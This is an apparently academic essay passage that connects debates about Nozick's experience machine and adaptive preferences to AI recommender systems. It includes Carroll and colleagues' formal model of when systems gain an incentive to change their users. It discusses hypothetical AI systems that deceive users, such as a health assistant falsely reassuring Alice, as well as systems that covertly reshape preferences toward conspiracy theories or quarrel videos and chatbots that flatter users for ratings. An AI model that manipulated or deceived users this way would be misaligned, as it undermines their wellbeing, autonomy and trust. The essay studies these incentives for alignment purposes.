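Smith also criticized De Brigard's surveys because the groups were small, the paper said little about how he ran the study, and the respondents were all students. Weijers replies that Smith's respondents, who came from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds, answered much like De Brigard's students. In similar stories, 71% of Smith's respondents and 59% of De Brigard's chose to stay on the machine. This gives some support to De Brigard's results, but it is a single comparison between two differently worded stories.

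Buscicchi replies more ambitiously that unrepresentative samples don't matter here, because the surveys are meant to challenge how philosophers have used the refusal as evidence, not to find out what humanity thinks. This works for a limited purpose, since philosophers have reason to distrust the original answers if an irrelevant change in wording shifts the answers of one group of students. But the argument against hedonism relies on the preferences of the vast majority of reasonable people. Anyone who uses a survey to test whether that majority exists needs to know whether the sample represents reasonable people in general, and classes of students and American online workers are weak evidence about people elsewhere.

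Smith objects most generally that every survey of this kind must fail, because a person filling in a form can't take on the state of mind of someone actually facing the machine. Buscicchi thinks this may be an advantage, since fear or excitement would make the judgment worse. He is right that the argument needs a judgment about what is good for a person, not a prediction of what people would do. But respondents can be calm without being careful, since a first-year student with a few minutes before a lecture has little reason to think hard about the rest of Boris's life.

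### Whether philosophers answer better

One response to these surveys is the expertise defense, which holds that philosophers' intuitions deserve more trust because philosophers are practiced at following the rules of a thought experiment. Guido Löhr (2018) tested this by giving several versions of the machine to philosophers and laypeople. Buscicchi reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople gave reasons that Löhr counted as failures of imagination. One philosopher, for example, wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

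This is good evidence that training doesn't make people ignore what they are told to ignore in a story, but weaker evidence that philosophers can't imagine the machine. The philosopher with a husband and son may have imagined it well and still thought that leaving them would be wrong, which is a judgment about what to do rather than about well-being.

The charge of inconsistency also assumes that the differences between versions don't matter. A philosopher could refuse the machine for herself, because her life is going well, and recommend it to a stranger whose life has been miserable and who therefore has more to gain.

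Philosophers may also have a bias that laypeople lack. Textbooks have long taught that one should refuse the machine, so philosophers who read the story usually know which answer their profession expects.

### Changing what the machine offers

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of their respondents accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's thought experiment, while 53% accepted an "experience pill" in its place. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the increase.

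But Buscicchi points out that the pill also differs from the machine in that it makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still lives among real friends and can still write a real novel. Their feelings may no longer fit their situation, though, since they might feel wonderful at a funeral. A person who values contact with reality could therefore consistently take the pill and refuse the machine. In the example of Alice and her health assistant, the pill resembles the case where she knows her readings are bad but they bother her less, while the machine resembles the case where she wrongly believes they are good.

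Rowland changed the amount of pleasure. In all of Weijers's stories the machine life is much more enjoyable, so people might choose it for Boris even if they think reality is good for him in itself, because they think that much pleasure is better still. Rowland calls this position "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism" and finds signs of it in De Brigard's results, where far more students preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco.

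To separate the value of reality from the value of extra pleasure, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy on the machine or in reality. Half of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in each. He also had to choose, because he would not go on living if he picked neither. Of 81 Mechanical Turk workers, 73 (90%) said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant, contrary to the story.

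The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland also argues that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two lives, so if only eight people chose the machine, at most about 16 were indifferent.

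The written explanations are the stronger part of this reply. Indifferent people might not split evenly, since choosing reality means giving up nothing in this story too. The survey gives fairly good evidence that most respondents thought reality was better for Boris, but no evidence of how much better they thought it was.

Kelly Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* that Nozick's machine and its successors offer much more than pleasure. They offer a rich life in which a person might pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, so someone who accepts may be attracted by those things and not be a hedonist. Inglis proposed a machine that supplies only pleasure, and found that people widely rejected it.

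This means the 55% who chose the machine for Boris may not have been endorsing hedonism. But rejecting pure pleasure doesn't show that people value reality. Someone could think that only experiences matter and still want a variety of them, including curiosity, surprise and the feeling of having finished something difficult. Inglis's result is therefore evidence against hedonism, but not against other mental state theories.

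### What the percentages measure

Stevenson offers an explanation for why the answers vary so much. He separates two sides of well-being, how a person is doing and how their life is going. The machine would do a great deal for the first and very little for the second, so people have to trade one against the other. The trade-off differs from story to story, so people's answers change even if their values stay the same. He also complains that the surveys allowed only two answers, so respondents couldn't say that they didn't know, that the choice was difficult, or that they were unsure they had chosen correctly.

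A little notation makes the trade-off clearer. With $g$ standing, as before, for the extra pleasure on the machine, let $w$ be the amount of pleasure a person would give up to stay in contact with reality, and $s$ the person's attachment to their present life, whether that is a bias or a reasonable loyalty to people they know. Someone living in reality refuses the machine when

$$w+s>g.$$

Someone who learns that they already live on the machine leaves it when

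$$w-s>g.$$

In Nozick's story, $w$ and $s$ both favor refusing, so we can't separate their effects. In the Monaco story, reality is more pleasant, so $g$ is presumably negative, and a person who gives reality any weight should leave unless $s$ is large. In Rowland's story, $g$ and $s$ are both close to zero, so even a tiny $w$ is enough for someone to choose reality.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes the refusal to status quo bias, along with risk aversion, which makes people wary of exchanging a life they know for one they don't. He also discusses Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfillment in simulated experiences. But those users know that the world is virtual, and they spend much of their time there with other real people. Their example shows that a partly virtual life can be satisfying, which Nozick didn't deny.

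The title also claims more than the 2010 results support. When De Brigard's students were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave everything familiar for those lives. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better. But if none of them cared about reality, and most were attached to the lives they had, it would be surprising for so many to choose to leave.

The answers about Boris give better evidence that people care about reality than the 84% refusal rate for Nozick's machine does. About 45% of Weijers's students recommended reality to Boris, even though he had no single status quo to protect and the machine would be vastly more enjoyable. They seem to have thought reality was worth giving up a good deal of pleasure. The other 55% may also have valued reality, but less than the pleasure on offer.

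These percentages measure how many people made a given choice, not how much weight they give to reality. Suppose that everyone valued reality at exactly 3 points of pleasure and had no attachment to their present life. They would all refuse a machine that offered 2 extra points and accept one that offered 4, so refusals would fall from 100% to zero even though nobody valued reality less. Weijers overlooks this when he infers from a fall in refusals from 58% to 32% that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. To find out how much people value reality, researchers would have to raise the pleasure on offer in known steps and see where each person changes their answer. Respondents can't tell from "vastly more enjoyable" how much pleasure they would be giving up.

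## Satisfaction that comes from changed beliefs or changed desires

The machine in these surveys deceives its user about everything. An assistant that falsely reassures Alice about her health deceives her about one thing, and a video feed that changes her tastes may not deceive her at all. The experience machine objection must therefore be revised before it applies to a system that maximizes predicted satisfaction, and it is much stronger when the system changes beliefs than when it changes desires.

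### The argument rebuilt

For changed beliefs, the argument could go like this:

1. A system that maximizes predicted satisfaction sometimes raises its score by making a user falsely believe that something they care about is going well.
2. Someone with such a false belief is worse off than someone who feels exactly the same and is right.
3. Therefore, such a system sometimes leaves a user worse off than an equally satisfied person whose beliefs are true.

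Premise 1 is a claim about software, so no thought experiment can support it. The experience machine is supposed to support Premise 2, which hedonists reject. Even someone who accepts Premise 2 for the machine might doubt it here, because the intuition comes from cases where someone is wrong about most of what matters in their life, like the businessman whose wife, children and partner all cheated him. The premises therefore need the words "something they care about". It is hard to believe that Alice's life goes worse because she wrongly thinks a comedian improvised a joke, but much easier to believe that it does if she is wrong about her heart.

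The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it compares Alice with someone equally satisfied who really is healthy. An honest assistant might leave her just as ill and much more worried. Whether honesty would then be better for her depends on how much pleasure is worth giving up for the truth, which the surveys didn't measure.

For changed desires, the argument needs an extra step:

1. A system that maximizes predicted satisfaction sometimes raises its score by changing what a user wants.
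2. Some of these changes come about in the wrong way.
3. Satisfying a desire that came about in the wrong way does a person less good than satisfying the desire it replaced.
4. Therefore, such a system sometimes leaves a user worse off than if it had satisfied the desires they had before.

The experience machine does not support premise 3, because this user, unlike the person in the tank, actually gets what they want. A critic therefore needs a separate argument for premise 3, and must also explain which ways of changing someone's desires are wrong to support premise 2.

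### What a hedonist can already condemn

Hedonists can criticize Alice's assistant without appealing to the experience machine, because they value pleasure rather than ratings. People may tap a heart out of politeness when Meta's chatbot says goodbye, and a hedonist would see no gain unless they also felt better. Even real pleasure can do more harm than good, as Alice's calm does if it keeps her from seeing a doctor she needs. Her family may suffer too, and if she finds out that the assistant misled her, she may stop believing it even when it gives her true good news.

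Hedonists can also judge experiences by what the person prefers instead of by how pleasant they are. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) calls this view Preference-Hedonism and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. According to Preference-Hedonism, thinking in torment was the better state for him. A system that tried to make each of Freud's conversations as pleasant as possible would have steered him toward the drugs.

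Hedonists are more lenient than most critics about changed desires. If a system gives someone new tastes that make them happier for the rest of their life, and nobody else suffers, a hedonist has no grounds to object.

### How desire theories escape the machine

Desire-satisfaction theories seem to explain what is wrong with the experience machine without claiming that reality is good in itself. Someone in the tank who wants to write a novel never writes one, so that desire goes unsatisfied.

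Parfit compares Preference-Hedonism with what he calls the Success Theory. Preference-Hedonism counts only people's preferences about what they can detect in their own minds, while the Success Theory counts all their preferences about their own lives. Suppose you strongly want other people not to deceive you, and someone deceives you so well that you never find out. According to Preference-Hedonism, you have lost nothing, but the Success Theory implies that your life has gone worse.

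The Success Theory counts only desires about your own life, which rules out some odd results. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting them to recover. They do, but he never hears about it, and he finds it implausible that their recovery made his own life better. In another of his cases, an exile tried hard to be a good parent but made mistakes that later ruined the children's lives. According to the Success Theory, the exile's life has gone worse even though they never learn of this, because being a successful parent was one of the things they most wanted.

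A chatbot could put someone in the exile's position. Suppose a parent asks it about every parenting decision, and it always answers that they are doing wonderfully. If the decisions were bad but the children suffer for them only after the parent has died, the parent stays satisfied for life.

This explanation works only while the person keeps the desire. Suppose technicians first remove a customer's desire for contact with reality, then replace the wish to write a great novel with a wish for the experience of writing one. The machine now gives the customer everything they want. A desire theorist could reply that the customer used to want something else, and Parfit's Success Theory does count past desires. But if old and new desires are weighed together, thirty years of fulfilling the new ones could easily outweigh the loss. Nozick avoids this problem because he refuses to make "getting whatever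 you desire" the primary standard.

Nozick's transformation machine also changes people, but it follows their wishes. He thinks it obvious that nobody would use it to become the person they wanted to be and then plug into the experience machine. If an AI system can change people, training on ratings favors whichever changes lead to high ratings, regardless of what users wish. Those changes may make users easier to satisfy by turning them into people they never wanted to become.

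The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes the problem harder for desire theorists. A happy person with a fulfilling life who took it would abandon their goals, their career and the people they love, but would be more satisfied over their lifetime, even measured by fulfilled desires. The essay's author thinks taking the pill could be worse for the person if they would rather honor their present attachments. I suspect many of the Mechanical Turk workers who turned down improved imitations of their friends would agree.

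### The fox who stops wanting the grapes

In a fable by Aesop and La Fontaine, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. He asks why wants should be the standard when a process that preempts the choice may have shaped them. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them.

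The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, points out that the fable doesn't quite fit Elster's idea of an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available. The fox mistakenly believes the grapes are sour, as Alice mistakenly believes she is healthy. A fox who stopped wanting the grapes would be making no mistake, and he would have what he wanted.

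Holton explains that Elster has two objections to treating the satisfaction of such desires as good enough. First, if people's desires adapted without limit, those desires would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the goal of satisfying them would give no guidance. Second, it seems that the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes.

Both objections apply to satisfaction scores. If a video service had complete control over what satisfied its viewers, it could reach the top score with any videos, so the score would no longer be evidence that some videos were better than others. The second objection supports premise 3 of the argument about changed desires, but only for someone who shares the intuition about the fox. A hedonist would instead ask whether the fox enjoys his afternoon as much without the grapes.

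The comparison with a recommender isn't exact. The fox's desire changes because he believes he can't have the grapes, and nobody profits from the change. A viewer's tastes may change because a service keeps showing them something, even if they could easily search for anything else, and the service may profit.

Elster objects to only some of the desires that adjust to circumstances. Someone who injures a knee and can no longer run might deliberately learn to love swimming. Elster calls this "character planning" and thinks it can be good for a person's autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways Elster separates character planning from sour grapes, and argues that none of them works.

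- Elster says that sour grapes is a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too.
- He also says that it happens behind the person's back. So do hunger and the desire for sleep, which don't threaten anyone's autonomy.
- Finally, he says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while character planning starts from preferences about what to prefer. Colburn replies that those preferences can themselves be oppressive.

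Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox no longer likes these grapes but presumably still likes ripe grapes, while the swimmer has come to care about the things that make swimming worthwhile. Bovens's test would be a poor defense against a recommender system that had a year to work, though, because the system could change the rest of a person's preferences to match.

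### The drug you never run out of

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you will always satisfy it in time. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

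According to what Parfit calls Summative theories, he has done you a favor. These theories give each desire a number for its strength, $s$, and add them up:

$$\sum_{\text{fulfilled}} s_i-\sum_{\text{unfulfilled}} s_j.$$

Suppose your desire each morning has a strength of 9, and your daily regret about being an addict has a strength of 2. Each day then adds a net 7, and a year of addiction adds 2,555. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life better in any way.

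A Summative theorist might try ignoring any desire a person would rather not have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state and would rather not have this desire, since without it the state wouldn't be painful. If the theory ignored this desire, it would imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone.

He prefers Global theories, which count only people's preferences about their lives, or parts of their lives, considered as a whole. You would rather not become an addict, and once you are one you would rather stop. On these theories only those preferences count, so the injections do you no good.

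Many measures of satisfaction are Summative. YouTube's "valued watchtime" is a running total, and someone could honestly give every video five stars while wishing they had never started watching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answers into account. This is closer to a Global measure, and Parfit's addict, asked the same question about the drug, would say that he wanted to spend no time on it.

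But even the Global theories could fail if the drug also made you delighted to be an addict. You would then prefer whichever life you were living, and Parfit says that in such cases we should compare the strength of the two preferences. By that rule, the injection would be good for you if it made you enthusiastic enough. So a system couldn't satisfy a Global theory just by giving people strong cravings, but it could by changing what they think of their lives as a whole.

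### Four tests of a legitimate change

People's preferences inevitably change, and a good teacher or a new friend often changes them for the better. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. There are at least four ways to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and I'll apply them to two imaginary people.

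Marta had always found opera pompous and didn't want to like it, though she did wish she were more open to music she didn't understand. A video service began to include an aria in a row of suggestions labeled as unlike her usual choices. She ignored it for weeks, then clicked. A year later she was going to the opera every month and was very glad of it.

Tom sang in a choir and wished he spent less time on his phone. The same service's algorithm found that he rarely stopped watching after midnight if the next clip showed strangers quarreling, so it queued up more quarrels. He never knew why. A year later, he has left the choir, which he now calls dull, and would rather watch quarrels. He would once have been horrified by this change, but he now says he is perfectly happy.

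| Test | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have approved beforehand? | No | No |
| Do they approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the change fit the preferences they wanted to have? | Yes | No |
| Did they direct the change, and could they have stopped it? | Mostly | Hardly |

Most people would probably say that Marta's change was fine and Tom's wasn't. Neither kind of approval can tell them apart.

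Requiring approval beforehand is too strict for Marta, who couldn't have known what loving opera would be like, but in principle it does protect Tom. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that if a recommender understood how an item would change someone's preferences, it could ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what a film contains. But no single clip turned Tom from a singer into someone who watches quarrels, so he might have agreed to each clip and still have rejected the year as a whole.

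People can approve of a change afterwards whether or not it was good for them. Parfit illustrates this with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose you would never regret either choice. If the lack of regret showed that you had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Similarly, Marta's delight doesn't show that opera was better for her than jazz, since a year of jazz might have delighted her too. Tom's approval is even weaker evidence, because it comes from the preferences that are being questioned.

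A third test uses people's preferences about their own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these "meta-preferences" and give the example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin add that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he misses out on so much good food. A recommender that avoided every change of taste would never offer him mushrooms. They also distinguish between disliking a preference and wanting to lose it, since many people are content to keep their guilty pleasures.

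Meta-preferences give the right answers for Marta and Tom, and Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but not your wish to be healthy. Still, they concede that a recommender could aim to change the meta-preferences first, after which the change in preferences would pass the test. If the service had persuaded Tom that wanting less time on his phone was snobbish, the test would not detect the manipulation.

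A meta-preference can also be the problem. Colburn describes a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she didn't have disobedient desires. It seems wrong to say she would be more autonomous if the wish to obey won. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary one.

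That leaves the process by which beliefs or desires change. Franklin and colleagues call people's preferences about how their preferences form "preference-change preferences", and argue that a change can match what someone wanted to become and still happen in an unacceptable way. They accept learning and deliberate character planning, but not manipulation or induced addiction. Colburn locates the fault in covert influence, but Tom's case shows that this may be too narrow. Tom didn't know why he was seeing quarrels, but he wasn't *necessarily* unaware of it, since someone could have told him and he might have kept watching.

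A broader version of the process test depends on how far a person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Tom does badly because the service acted when he was least able to stop. Marta does well but not perfectly, since she never set out to like opera and the company had its own reasons for wanting her to watch. Someone who suspected that opera had merit and spent a season trying to appreciate it would do better than Marta.

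I think this is the most useful of the four tests, but it doesn't settle whether a change was good for the person. People can freely choose to spend their lives badly. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Bad processes can also have good results. Suppose Marta came to love opera because the service played her arias after midnight, when she was too tired to turn them off. She might have good reason to resent the company, but I doubt she would get less out of *Tosca*.

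This is a serious problem for premise 3, which makes the value of satisfying a desire depend partly on its origin. A critic could give up the premise and say that the service wronged Marta without making her life worse. Or they could say that manipulation is bad for a person in itself. Parfit includes being manipulated among the things that might be bad for people on an objective list theory, and Nozick thinks that part of what people want is to actually choose, and to choose freely, rather than only seem to. On this second view, Marta's life contains one bad thing and a great deal of good. This view seems more plausible to me, but it implies that a manipulated user can be better off overall.

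### When influence counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks the idea of manipulation into four parts, any of which a definition might include.

- A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. If the service's reward depended on watch time, it had an incentive to keep Tom up.
- It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This is meant to separate systematic behavior from accidents, and doesn't imply that the system has a mind.
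- Its influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how it is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- Its influence is harmful, on one definition the paper discusses, if the person would have been better off overall without it.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to do so if it has too little data or training. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained system acting at random could, by an extraordinary fluke, manipulate someone perfectly.

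If the definition left out intent, it would count some accidents as manipulation, such as when a recommender shows a quarrel video once at random and happens to keep someone watching. But intent is hard to establish without knowing what a system predicts its actions will do, and many systems contain no prediction that anyone can read directly. Researchers could instead change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. If quarrels stopped keeping Tom awake and the service soon switched to something else that did, that would suggest the effect was not just an accident.

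The paper uses covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. This leaves out a very common case. Tom might know that the service is designed to keep him watching, resent it and watch anyway. He hasn't agreed, but nobody has coerced him in the paper's sense, which requires leaving him only one acceptable choice. Ashton and Franklin take the better view that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works.

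Manipulation doesn't require lies. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes. Alice's assistant does something similar when it mentions only her good readings. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false.

By these standards, Nozick's experience machine isn't manipulative, since its customers know what it will do and agree to it before they enter. If the machine has a fault, it is that life on it goes less well. The service did manipulate Tom, but he may be no less happy. Showing that a system manipulates people therefore doesn't show that it makes their lives worse.

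Harm is the hardest part to define. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it back, but it is doubtful that this harms them. To say whether Tom is worse off, we need a theory of well-being, and hedonists and their critics will disagree about him as they do about the machine. We also need a baseline, because his tastes would have changed somewhat in a year without the service. The paper warns against using his original preferences, since people change anyway and often for the better. But his life without any recommender isn't a neutral baseline either if he would have spent the year growing bitter about politics with his neighbors. Researchers who write a formal objective to discourage manipulation still have to choose a baseline, and that choice partly determines which changes the system will treat as harmful.

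## Formal models of the incentive to change the user

Whether a video service changed Tom's tastes depends on which other way his year might have gone we compare it with. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her health assistant, built a mathematical model that makes this comparison explicit. They use it to work out which objectives reward a system for changing its user. Their results assume that the system maximizes its objective perfectly, which no real system does.

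### A decision process whose user can change

Engineers often model a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state $s$ and the system takes an action $a$. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores the step. The best policy has the highest expected total over the optimization horizon of $H$ steps:

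$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

For a video service, the state might be the time of day and the available videos, the action might be the next video to show, and the reward might be the viewer's rating. Because the reward function $R$ is fixed, the same video in the same circumstances always gets the same rating, so the model cannot represent a viewer whose tastes change.

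A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule covers the user as well as the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges the next action. Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps where the user would be in a different cognitive state. For example, Tom the choir singer can give a low score to showing quarrels to his later self, even though his later self enjoys them. In practice, $R_\theta$ is what developers would learn by asking a person in state $\theta$ to evaluate every step.

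An ordinary model can include $\theta$ in its state $s$. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective for a DR-MDP has an equivalent in an ordinary model whose state records everything that has happened so far. But someone has to choose the objective first. When $\theta$ is part of the state, the obvious choice is to score each step by the user's evaluation at that moment, and designers can easily overlook that this is a choice.

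The baseline in the model is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a user passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the user if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences how the user develops. If even one maximizing policy does not, there is no incentive in this sense.

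This definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor who gets a student to love algebra counts. Any difference in the probabilities is enough, however small. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

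In the paper's main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
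| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

The appendix gives these four payoffs for an example about a personal trainer that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Suppose the system maximizes what they call real-time reward, which scores each step by the evaluation of the user as they are at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

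Natural Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100. The video changes him into influenced Bob, who gives every later one 100. Over $H$ steps, showing conspiracy videos every time earns $-100+100(H-1)$, while doing nothing earns $10H$.

| Steps counted | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob gives a higher total reward than leaving him alone when $100H-200>10H$, which is true for three or more steps. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because waiting before the first video wastes steps that could have earned 100 each, and stopping later loses 100 because influenced Bob hates being left alone. Two tables in the appendix give lower thresholds for this example, but those thresholds don't match the payoffs.

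Natural Bob would have scored three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. His score counts for only the first step, because Bob's preferences have changed by the second.

One might object that if natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first video should reflect all the years that will follow, so it should fall as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. Real-time reward needs a way to weigh the two Bobs' scores against each other, and neither Bob is a neutral judge of how to do that.

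A system that maximizes a user's total ratings can even act against the preferences of both the original user and the influenced one. Suppose a user initially rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, but after being influenced rates them 25 and 20. The user prefers to be left alone in both states. Over ten steps, leaving the user alone earns 50, while influencing them for nine steps and leaving them alone on the tenth earns 185, because the influenced user rates both actions higher.

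A hedonist might accept this result if the scores measured pleasure on a common scale, since the influenced user would be happier. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what both versions of the user agree on. Their position is easier to defend when the scores are ratings, because a user who had only started rating more leniently would give the same scores without being any happier.

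In the personal trainer example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her. Once nudged, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's, so an objective based only on payoffs must treat the two cases alike, though many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A fuller model could include more about each case, but someone would still have to decide which extra facts matter. That decision raises the same questions about legitimate change that distinguished Marta's opera from Tom's quarrels.

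### When influence always pays in the end

The three-step threshold depends on invented payoffs, but Theorem 1, the paper's main formal result, gives a general condition. The theorem applies to a finite DR-MDP without randomness, in which the user has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The user starts in $\theta_A$, moves to $\theta_B$ only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never goes back.

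The theorem compares long-run average rewards. Suppose a policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$ with the user in cognitive state $\theta$ and earns a total real-time reward of $G_n$ in its first $n$ steps. Then $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ is the value that the average reward per step, $G_n/n$, approaches as $n$ grows.

Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'$ the state just after the user changes, and $\Pi_A$ the set of policies that never change the user. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

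$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_B)-\max_{\pi_A\in\Pi_A}\bar r(\pi_A,s_0,\theta_A)>\epsilon.$$

Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough.

If a system can get more reward per step from the changed user than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then with enough time every optimal policy changes the user. Reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps and may lose a great deal of reward, but this loss happens only once. The advantage afterwards grows with every step, so it eventually exceeds the loss.

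"Eventually" may be a long time. If the system loses 10,000 points by changing a user and then gains 0.1 more per step, it recovers the loss only after 100,000 steps. The theorem doesn't give the threshold for real people, because that would require knowing the losses and gains. It doesn't quite cover Bob's case, since he changes back if the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies as long as the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

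The condition is defined without reference to deception or harm. A system could meet it by teaching someone to enjoy cooking or by lowering someone's standards, and the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

Theorem 1 might suggest that developers should use short horizons. A system that counts only the next step gains nothing from Bob's later enthusiasm. A short horizon also prevents some kinds of influence, since a system can't learn a plan that takes twenty steps if its training covers only ten.

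Planning further ahead can make a system less likely to change the user, as an example with clickbait shows. Someone who trusts a news feed rates a sensational headline highly at first, but then becomes disillusioned and rates later items lower. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 3 and a good article 2, while a disillusioned reader rates both 0. A system that maximizes the next rating chooses clickbait and loses the reader's trust. A system that maximizes the sum of the next two ratings chooses an article first, because an article followed by clickbait totals 5, while clickbait followed by anything totals 3. If it makes a new two-step plan before every step, it keeps choosing articles, because each plan puts clickbait second.

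So a longer horizon can remove a harmful influence by taking its later downsides into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. They warn that the same change could make it worthwhile to get viewers addicted, which takes more steps than clickbait.

Some kinds of influence are dangerous only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. The first two steps of influence earn −10 each, and later steps earn 9, then 8, then 7, and so on, as if the novelty were wearing off.

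| Steps counted | Leave the user alone | Influence the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user is optimal only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who found the problem at ten steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to below 6 steps or lengthening it to above 15, but either change might create a different problem. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which each extra step changes whether influence is optimal, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

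These examples help explain a disagreement among earlier researchers that Carroll and colleagues describe. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic, meaning that they count only the immediate reward, to avoid influence incentives. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues gave examples of systems with a one-step horizon that still had such incentives. They can both be right, because myopia removes the incentive for influence that reduces reward now and increases it later, as with Bob, but not for influence that increases reward immediately. For example, a myopic chatbot can still have an incentive to flatter a user for a good rating on its next reply.

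It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Krueger and colleagues point out that the way developers train a myopic system may accidentally reveal the value of influence to it. Carroll and colleagues work through a case based on YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose one video at a time but based each choice on a prediction of how long the viewer would watch during the whole session.

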